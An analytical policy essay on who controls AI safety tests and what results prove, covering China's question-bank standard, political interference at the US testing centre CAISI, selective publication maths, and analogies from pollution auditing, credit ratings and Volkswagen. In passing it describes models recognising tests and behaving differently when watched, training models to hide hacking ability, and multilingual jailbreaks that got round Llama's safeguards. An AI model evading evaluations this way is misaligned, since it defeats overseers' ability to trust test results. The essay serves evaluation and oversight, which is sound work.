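The first question bank has to cover 31 listed risks, with at least 50 questions on each of the 17 that concern political or discriminatory content and at least 20 on each of the others. People check one sample of answers, and the company checks further samples with keyword searches and an automatic classifier. At least 90% of the answers in each sample have to pass.

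A company can predict its result well from these numbers. If 92% of a model's answers are acceptable overall, a random sample of 1,000 will reach the pass mark about 99% of the time. At 88%, it will do so about 3% of the time. The company can run the test in private and keep working on the model until it passes. An American developer waiting for the NSA's verdict has no comparable way to prepare.

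Because the rule is public, outsiders can also criticise it. For example, a model can fail completely on one risk and still meet an overall pass mark. If a risk has 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, a model that gives unacceptable answers to all 50 loses only 2.5 percentage points. A separate minimum score for each risk would prevent this.

Companies can use the published standard to prepare, but the regulator can still apply a test it hasn't published. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that Chinese officials were also putting their own questions to companies' models. An employee of one company said the company failed at first, got no clear reason, and had to guess what to change.

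### Training to the test

A company that writes its own test can easily train for it. It can teach the model approved answers to all 2,000 questions, or add a filter that blocks telltale words. The document recommends refreshing the question banks at least monthly, which makes memorising individual answers less useful, but the company still has an advantage because it also writes the new questions.

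Training a model for a known test does less damage to the Chinese test than it would to the American one. The Chinese standard tests how a service behaves, and a company that trains its model to give acceptable answers is partly doing what the regulator wants. Some of that training will carry over to customers' questions, although the model may still fail when someone words a request in an unexpected way. The NSA is trying to measure what a model can do. Training a model to fail known hacking tasks would hide the ability without removing it, and a criminal who got around the training could use that ability in full.

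China's example therefore shows that a government can publish sample sizes, pass marks and categories while keeping the questions private, but not that the United States could safely publish its hacking tasks.

### Political content

The first of the 31 risks are violations of "core socialist values", including inciting the subversion of state power, harming the country's image and undermining national unity. A model loses marks for the wrong answer about Taiwan or the Communist Party in the same test that checks for discrimination and obscenity. A single pass rate covers all 31 risks, so knowing only that a chatbot passed doesn't show how much of the result reflects safety rather than political obedience.

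The limit on refusals adds to the pressure because it makes it hard for a cautious company to have its model avoid politics altogether. The questions that a model should answer include at least 20 each on China's political system, its beliefs and its image. Those 60 questions are 12% of the smallest permitted bank, so a model that refused them all would almost certainly break the 5% limit. The model therefore has to answer at least some of them, and its answers have to be acceptable.

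The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that American reviews could go the same way. It argues that if the White House can hold up a developer's revenue, it can ask for concessions, and that a request about hacking safeguards today could become one about speech later. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines an administration secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of release.

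Neither offers evidence that this has happened in the reviews, and the order limits the classified test to hacking ability. Under the GSA's contract clause, the government openly tests models it buys for "unsolicited ideological content," but a company can refuse those terms and still sell to everyone else. A condition on release would affect every user. In China anyone can read the political requirements and count the questions. If an American official added a political requirement to the framework, or imposed one informally while a company waited for approval, the public would probably learn of it only from the company, which would have little reason to complain while it was trying to release a product.

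## Political control over the government's own testers

Because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, everyone who picks its director, sets its priorities or clears its publications ultimately answers to the president. Officials have used this control repeatedly since 2025. They announced some of their decisions, and reporters learned of others from anonymous sources. There is no public evidence that any official has changed a test result.

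### An unpublished study

The earliest case involves a different NIST programme, called ARIA. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to break several AI systems, including Meta's open model Llama. They found 139 new ways round the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Llama, for example, would share information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The researchers also tried out NIST's own framework for classifying such risks, and some of its categories were reportedly too vague to use.

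NIST never released the report. A participant confirmed this in a note on a Williams College website, *unofficial publication* (2025), and invited readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025. Several people told WIRED anonymously that NIST held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's summary of the story. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

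If those people are right, officials guessed what the new administration would dislike, so it didn't have to suppress anything. Such self-censorship is harder to detect than an order, which somebody can leak. The officials may have guessed wrong. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for the same kind of testing, although it also called for removing terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from the framework. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden too.

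### The mission after June 2025

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the centre in June 2025, complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security, FedScoop reported. The centre's duties stayed much the same, but their emphasis changed. NIST now tells it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In March 2026 its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented five focus areas, listed in NIST (2026): spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking the competition with China, helping to deploy American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Tests of hacking ability fit under the fourth, but a study of whether American chatbots discriminate against job applicants doesn't obviously fit under any of them.

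This is the easiest of the interventions to defend. Elected governments are entitled to decide what to investigate with public money, and this one announced its decision, so Congress and voters could object. British ministers had made nearly the same choice four months earlier. A narrower mission also doesn't make hacking scores less accurate. But if CAISI reports no discrimination in American models, the most likely reason is that it hasn't looked for any.

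### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, then replaced him within days. A department official said only that it had decided to go in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story that also appeared in the Hindustan Times, reports that, according to unnamed people, the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign, and that some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

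Conflict of interest could have been a legitimate reason, since the tester would be led by someone who had just left one of the companies it tests. But no official has given that reason on the record, and a strict rule against such appointments would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. If the objection was to Anthropic in particular, future candidates will have noticed that the job depends on what the White House thinks of their last employer.

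Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios, and an unnamed department official said his appointment had always been temporary (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The department's April statement had called him simply the next director. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. The public evidence that Burns was ousted is much stronger than the evidence that Fall was.

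Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, also took over as acting head of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks. Sixteen weeks later, CAISI still had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

None of this makes a particular test wrong. In July the technical staff still included Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment, and Transformer described the centre's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. The turnover matters more when a finding is unwelcome, because someone has to argue for releasing it, and an acting head who also runs the rest of NIST has the agency's other work to protect.

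### The agreements and the reports

The Commerce Department took down the notice of CAISI's May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI within weeks of posting it, and the notice was still missing from NIST's list of CAISI news in late November. The Journal's unnamed sources said White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished the executive order on frontier models. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) still describes what the notice announced. The agreements presumably still stand, but outsiders lost the government's own statement of which companies had agreed to testing, and for what purpose.

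A more serious instruction followed in June, when National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the new order into effect, according to the Journal's sources. Testing continued internally. Officials don't seem to have confirmed the instruction publicly. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied it when asked, saying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the administration was "working closely together".

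The motive may have been rivalry between agencies more than a wish to hide bad news. Some officials told the Journal they thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and they took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say. A national security memo that month left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. The White House also didn't name CAISI among the agencies behind Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

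### What CAISI has published since June

The Associated Press overstated the case when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list includes three later assessments of models: GLM-5.2 on 17 July, Kimi K3 on 23 July, and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in mid-August. The list also includes new guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation, and the centre published its draft on uplift studies in November. The guidance is consistent with the reported instruction, which covered assessments of particular models and not advice on method.

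All three assessments are of Chinese models. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of those, so officials may have treated them as exempt from the halt. The Kimi K3 report was also a joint one with the British, who could presumably have published their own results anyway. Or the White House may have quietly relaxed the halt. It was supposed to last while the government implemented the order, but the GLM-5.2 report came out more than two weeks before the agencies finished their framework.

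Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. Khanna complained that the latest ones no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the plan specifically asks for this. The main findings in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) cover ability, safeguards and security, but not censorship. This omission is some evidence against the view that CAISI simply publishes whatever makes Chinese models look bad.

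Assessments of American models were already rare before June. NIST's list has only two that focus on them, both joint tests with the British institute from late 2024. Since then, American models have appeared in CAISI's assessments mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. The June instruction therefore stopped fewer reports on American models than the headlines implied, though it may have blocked some that staff were preparing.

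### What silence is worth

Suppose CAISI tests 100 American models. Twenty of them have a serious fault, and the tests catch 18 of the 20.

1. If CAISI publishes every fault it finds, it issues 18 reports and says nothing about the other 82 models. Only two of those 82 are faulty, so a customer who finds no report on a model can put the chance of a serious fault at about 2%, down from 20%.

2. If officials withhold half of the 18 reports, CAISI is silent about 91 models, of which 11 are faulty. The chance of a fault is now 12%.

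3. If officials withhold all 18, CAISI is silent about all 100 models. The chance is 20%, exactly what the customer would have assumed without any testing.

A customer who doesn't know how many reports officials withhold can't tell which of these cases applies. The absence of a report may still be informative, but nobody outside the government can say how informative, so a cautious customer has to disregard it. The customer also can't tell whether officials withheld a report or never ran the test.

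Selective publication would be worse for the companies than a complete halt. If CAISI could release clean results but not bad ones, it would publish 82 reports, and all 18 models without one would be faulty. Readers who knew the rule would then treat a missing report as a warning, which they would have no reason to do if CAISI published nothing.

Unpublished tests can still be useful, because CAISI can tell a developer about a fault and the developer can fix it. The models might then be safer than the customer's 20% suggests. But the customer would have to trust either a government that hasn't said which models it tested or a developer with a product to sell.

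### The case for staying close to the White House

Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that officials had asked the centre's staff in the autumn to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, but the account fits the reported plan in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

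Some people think the arrangement could help by making the centre more prominent and perhaps better funded. The events of June give them a fair argument, since the centre's distance from the White House hadn't made it influential. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government forced the company to withdraw it, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Yet Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers.

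The White House may now want testers of its own. In October Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the president's new AI task force, said the task force was considering how the government could check companies' safety claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He said officials wouldn't just "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". CAISI already has people who know how to do such checks.

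Security is also a reason for restraint in publishing, because an account of how to get round a model's safeguards helps attackers until the developer fixes the weakness. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces a June letter in which Budd, a Republican, accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and asked the White House to let CAISI publish only "to the extent possible". But the security risk is mainly a reason to delay reports and leave out dangerous details. It doesn't explain why the notice about the agreements had to be removed. It also fits poorly with the exceptions, since OpenAI can repair a model on its own servers before a report appears, but nobody can recall an open-weight Chinese model that people have already downloaded.

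The word "informally" is the most troubling part of the new arrangement. Formal reporting usually produces memos that Congress or a court can later demand, but a phone request to soften a finding, or to withhold it until after a product launch, may leave no record. Five Democratic senators had raised a related concern on 3 August about changes that officials ask developers to make to their models. They asked what legal authority supports such requests, including informal ones, and how the administration records them (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the government's benchmarking.

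### How the British institute compares

The UK institute has far more money than CAISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer puts CAISI's funding at $15 million for 2026 and the British figure at almost six times that. Its CAISI figure is higher because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Both comparisons imply British funding of roughly $80–90 million.

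| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Power to compel developers | None | None |
| Head in autumn 2026 | NIST's director, as acting head | Its own director |
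| Assessments focused on American models in 2026 | None on NIST's list | Several |

The British institute is at least as close to its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, became its interim director. Ministers changed its priorities with a single announcement and could probably stop its reports just as easily. So far they have let it publish faults in American companies' models as well as its own mistakes. It has also used its work to inform regulation and partnered with other agencies.

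*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses three conditions for accountability: others must be able to see what a body does, a competent forum must be able to make it justify itself, and the forum must be able to impose consequences. The paper applies them to arrangements for overseeing AI, but they also suit a government tester. The UK institute does well on the first condition. On the second, its director answered to a parliamentary committee chair in September about the model that Anthropic had withheld. The institute is weaker on the third, because a committee can criticise a minister's decision about it but can't overrule that decision.

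CAISI has become harder to observe, and Congress has had trouble getting explanations. Budd, the five senators and Khanna all wrote to the administration between June and August. The senators wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days and Khanna wanted one by 1 September, but neither request seems to have received a public answer. Congress has stronger tools than letters, including subpoenas and control of the budget.

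The two governments also have different things to lose. Most of the frontier models the UK institute tests come from American companies, so a bad result doesn't embarrass a British national champion. But Britain needs these companies' consent to test new models, so its officials have a reason to be tactful.

### Putting the centre in law

Two proposals in Congress would make CAISI's position more secure. The House Science Committee took up one of them, the AI Security and Innovation Act, in the last week of June 2026. The bill would write the centre's existing role into law, authorise $20 million for it and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Lawmakers had wanted more money, but a House rule capped the amount, according to Transformer.

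The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, goes much further. It would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the private organisations that audit developers. In July the bill was still a discussion draft, and most Democrats objected to how broadly it would override state AI laws. Neither proposal seems to have become law by early December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

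A law would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre or rewrite its mission by press release, but it would not necessarily have prevented the events of 2026. It would need to include a duty to publish to stop an order like the one in June, and rules on dismissing the director to protect somebody in Burns's position. Moving the centre to another department would address a different problem, which is that the Commerce Department's main purpose is to promote economic growth. Some lawmakers have discussed the departments of Energy, State and War as alternatives, though a move to the Department of War would probably not make publication easier.

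OpenAI has been one of the centre's most prominent supporters. In the week Trump signed the executive order, it published a policy blueprint calling for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing and already had relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI also talked with administration officials about preserving the centre's power, according to the Journal's sources.

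OpenAI may prefer a competent civilian tester that it has worked with since 2024 to security agencies with a secret threshold. Customers would benefit from that too, if CAISI could publish its results. OpenAI may also be defending the least demanding tester available. CAISI needs the company's agreement to test, can't block a release and hasn't published an assessment focused on an OpenAI model since 2024. OpenAI's position on a law that let CAISI test without permission and publish its findings would be better evidence of which motive matters more. Support for the AI Security and Innovation Act wouldn't settle the question, because that bill would largely preserve what the centre already does.

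## How control of a test changes what its result proves

Suppose 70% of new AI models are safe in some respect, such as refusing to help with a chemical weapon. A test passes 95% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 665 safe and 60 unsafe ones will pass, so a reader who learns that a model passed can be about 92% sure it is safe.

If each developer runs three independent tests and publishes only a pass, nearly all of the 700 safe models will pass at least once. An unsafe model has a 51% chance (0.8³) of failing all three, so 146 of the 300 unsafe models will also have a pass to announce. A reader who sees a pass can now be only 83% sure that the model is safe, even though the test is just as accurate as before and the announcement has the same wording.

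The general rule is easiest to write with odds, the chance of safety divided by the chance of danger:

odds after the news = odds before × P(news if safe) / P(news if unsafe)

The "news" here is the announcement, not the test result. With one test the fraction is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. If a developer can run n tests and publish only a pass, it is

(1 − 0.05ⁿ) / (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

which is about 2 for three tests and 1.1 for ten. After ten tries, a published pass raises the reader's confidence from 70% to just 72%.

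A more accurate test doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a test passes 99% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, and developers can try it three times and publish only a pass. A reader who sees a pass can then be 90% sure the model is safe, which is slightly less sure than after a pass on a single honest run of the cruder test.

Unreported retesting also hurts honest developers. If half of developers run one test and half run three, and outsiders can't tell which is which, a pass supports 87% confidence for all of them. A developer that tested only once therefore has a reason to want a public record of every attempt.

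This assumes the tries are independent. If an unsafe model that passes once would pass every time, extra tries don't help the developer, and a pass still means a 92% chance that the model is safe. Real repeats are probably somewhere between independent and identical. A developer can make its tries more independent by hiring different evaluators.

### When the tester wants a fail, or can stay silent

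Some evaluators benefit when a model fails. A company may sell the remedy, an agency may want a bigger budget, or a government may want to discredit a foreign competitor. If an evaluator runs the original test once and always publishes the result, a fail leaves a 13% chance that the model is safe. If it can run three tests and publish only a fail, about 100 of the 700 safe models will fail at least one by chance, and a published fail leaves a 25% chance that the model is safe. A fail from such an evaluator still suggests that the model is unsafe, but less strongly.

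Withholding results works differently when a company gets only one attempt. Scale AI's 2025 arrangement with the US institute let companies test a model once and then choose whether to share the result. A model with a pass published under that rule still has a 92% chance of being safe, because the company could not retry the test. But if half of all developers take the test, regardless of how safe their models are, and publish only passes, a model with no published result has a 58% chance of being safe, since it may have failed the test or never taken it.

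| Rule | What the public sees | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| One test, always published | A pass | 92% |
| One test, always published | A fail | 13% |
| Three tests, only a pass published | A pass | 83% |
| Three tests, all published | One pass and two fails | 4% |
| Three tests, only a fail published | A fail | 25% |
| Half of developers test once, only passes published | Nothing | 58% |

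The third and fourth rows can describe the same model. A developer with one pass and two fails could truthfully announce only the pass, and readers would be 83% sure the model was safe when the full record shows it is almost certainly unsafe. A result's credibility depends as much on the rule for choosing and releasing it as on the test's accuracy.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which four economists, working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, took control of testing away from some factories and left it with others. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with AI developers.

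Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to get a yearly audit from an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. There were safeguards on paper: auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, while plants reported paying 24,000 on average. People in the trade said that a report could cost as little as 10,000, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

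The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half to new rules, which ran for two years.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.

2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.

3. Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.

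4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges took surprise measurements at some of those plants too, so the researchers had close to accurate measurements for both groups.

Auditors working under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where a reading looks compliant without being suspiciously low. The colleges found 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

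The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit. Firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The same firm reported more truthfully when its client couldn't replace it, so the new rules didn't work only by attracting better auditors.

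About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how much readings usually vary). Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain why honest audits changed behaviour mainly at the dirtiest plants. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off the power, in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was only slightly over.

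J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutants, although the paper found no significant change in air pollution alone. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so officials have no say in the choice either.

The study has limits. The researchers tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Around 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year. Over a longer period, the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors they were checking.

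The spot checks would carry over to AI most easily. A second tester could rerun a random fifth of the results on the same version of a model. If an evaluator had falsified ten results, there would be an 89% chance that the second tester would check at least one of them. A shared fund for AI evaluators would copy the second change. Random assignment would be harder because AI has only a handful of frontier developers and few evaluators able to test their models, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms.

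A second inspection can roughly measure a chimney's true emissions, but rerunning an AI test shows only whether the first evaluator ran it faithfully, not whether the model is dangerous. The Gujarat regulator could also shut a plant down. CAISI and the UK institute can't stop a release, so more truthful reports from them might change developers' behaviour less.

### Ratings that the borrower paid for

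Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the company issuing the debt usually picks and pays the agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crash, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, but also faulty computer models, a lack of resources and weak public oversight, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of payment alone.

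Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that come closer. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, an internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

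Private AI evaluators are in a similar position, since losing one of a few large clients could ruin them. Government testers don't depend on developers' fees, but they do depend on developers for access to unreleased models. An agency that fears losing access has much the same reason to soften a report as an auditor that fears losing a fee. There is no public evidence that either agency has done so, and the UK institute's reports of cheating by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suggest that it isn't especially timid.

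### A government test that cars could recognise

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The software used inputs such as steering wheel position, speed and the length of the drive, which closely matched the published test procedure. It ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

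The government wrote the test, set the limit, and measured the cars' laboratory emissions correctly. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted cheating after regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its next model year of diesel cars.

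An AI model that recognises a test has the same effect on the calculation. If half of the unsafe models recognise the test and always pass it, the overall pass rate for unsafe models rises from 20% to 60%, and a pass supports only 79% confidence that the model is safe. If all of them do, that confidence falls to 69%, slightly lower than it was before the reader learned of the pass. In that case, publishing every result wouldn't help, because the unsafe models would have passed every test.

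*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) considers a case where a malicious model would misbehave on 1% of all inputs. A thousand clean tests would then cut the chance that a model is malicious from 50% to below 1 in 20,000, but only if the model acts the same way in tests and in use.

In one respect the problem is worse with AI than with diesel cars, because engineers had to program the cars to detect emissions tests. An AI model can learn to tell tests from real use during training without anyone intending it, so investigators may find no document showing intent to cheat. Anthropic and the UK institute already disagree about whether this ability explains newer models' better behaviour.

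The road tests that caught Volkswagen are harder to copy for AI. A car produces exhaust whenever it runs, so a few long drives were enough. A model might misbehave in one conversation out of 100,000, and the developer usually holds the logs. Unannounced tests that look like ordinary use would help. An outside evaluator can run them as a customer on a public model, but not on a model that nobody outside the company can use yet.

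### Developers' scores against outsiders' scores

Outside checks of developers' figures are uncommon. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. In 22 of the 40, developers had copied some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports, so differences in set-up could account for part of an apparent lead.

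When outsiders have rerun a test, their results have often been close to the developers' published scores. Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, on the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. None of the published scores differed significantly from Epoch's. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5 and Epoch got 84.5%, while xAI had reported 87.5% for Grok 4 and Epoch got 87%. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers, and these averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's.

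This is good evidence against large-scale lying on that benchmark. It can't rule out small exaggerations, because a single model's gap had to reach roughly four to six points to be significant. It also can't rule out contamination, which would have inflated Epoch's scores too. Similarly, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score but still disagreed with DeepSeek's overall claim.

A check like Epoch's cannot detect whether a developer chose its published score from several attempts. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 243 models and two million head-to-head comparisons from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. They found an unstated policy that let a few developers try many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tried 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

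The Arena was an independent test by most definitions, since it had begun as an academic project and its users wrote the questions and cast the votes. But Meta could choose which of its results the public saw, and Singh and colleagues showed through simulations and an experiment with their own models that this choice raises scores. Meta's GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick was within Epoch's margin of error, so a company can report one test accurately and still benefit from selection on another.

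The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, a competing developer, and that they began the study after noticing that the Arena seemed to show their own model to users less often than others. Their main remedy, which doesn't require anyone to trust them, is for the Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three.

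### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is the best-documented case of a developer paying for an outsider's test. Epoch AI built it, and OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms. OpenAI owns the problems and receives all the questions, along with the solutions to all but 50. Epoch may test any model and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

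Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying. In an early response to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said its contract had limited what it could say and OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch later clarified that the contract hadn't stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

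OpenAI said in December that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, while most rival models solved about 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the figure but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it ran its own test on the held-out problems, The Decoder reported. The following April, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and found that it solved about 10%.

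The gap doesn't show that OpenAI lied or trained on the problems. Dataconomy (2025) reports that the public model was a different version, which OpenAI had tuned for chat and everyday products, and that it had less computing power than the December version. Epoch's result for the smaller o3-mini also differed from OpenAI's. In a comment in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, more computing power or a different selection of problems, but said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

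In December 2024 the public had a score that OpenAI had measured, on problems it owned, with a set-up it had chosen, for a version of the model that customers never received. Each of these might have been harmless, but no outsider could check. Epoch had kept the right to test any model and publish the result. Without that right, the 25% score might have gone unchallenged. The held-out set gives less protection, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the set's 50 questions.

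### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers who check safety-critical software distinguish technical, managerial and financial independence, following IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software.

A checker has technical independence if its staff didn't help develop the product and they form their own understanding of it with their own methods. It has managerial independence if it decides what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings without the developer's approval. It has financial independence if the developer doesn't control its budget.

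Gujarat's auditors had technical independence from the start, since they hadn't built the factories. The reforms gave them the other two kinds, and the same audit firms reported much more truthfully. In contrast, Epoch, which built FrontierMath, had its own mathematical expertise and could publish scores freely, but it took OpenAI's money and needed OpenAI's consent to disclose the funding.

| Tester | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
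|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's auditors, old rules | Yes | No | No |
| Gujarat's auditors, new rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Epoch AI on FrontierMath | Largely | Partly | No |
| UK AISI | Largely | Partly | Yes |
| CAISI | Partly | Little | Yes |

The ratings in the last two rows are judgments, mainly about independence from developers. Taxpayers fund both agencies, so no developer can cut their budgets. CAISI's technical rating is lower because it worked on datasets with Microsoft, and its managerial rating is lower because it was reportedly ordered to stop publishing. Both agencies depend on developers for access.

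A government test could be financially independent of the developer but not independent in any other way. A ministry might pay for the test out of taxes, with no money from the developer, while a contractor that also sells training data to the developer writes the tasks, the developer picks the version and the dates, and a minister decides whether to make the result public.

A government that funds testing also has interests of its own. It may be a large customer of the company being tested, or may want its national industry to win, and a minister can threaten the tester's budget as effectively as a client can. The definition in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) requires a checker to be neither paid by nor answerable to the organisation it checks. A government agency can meet that definition and still answer to someone who cares a great deal about the result.

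Private evaluators of AI lack managerial independence more than any other kind. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that developers largely control what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays for it and what becomes public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) gave all 12 developers it examined a score of zero on whether they commit to letting outside evaluators write their reports without suppression. Developers may still allow critical reports, as several have.

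Technical independence can also be weaker than it looks. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite Bogen and colleagues, who warn that shared friends, careers and ideas about risk could produce a "monoculture". Two organisations with separate budgets might then overlook the same danger because their staff trained in the same place.

### Independent and wrong

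An outsider with no stake in the result can still test badly. If the evaluator in the opening calculation were independent but inexpert, its test might pass 80% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones. A pass would then support only 79% confidence that the model is safe, even if the evaluator published every result. That is lower than the 83% from the expert developer that ran three tests and hid its failures.

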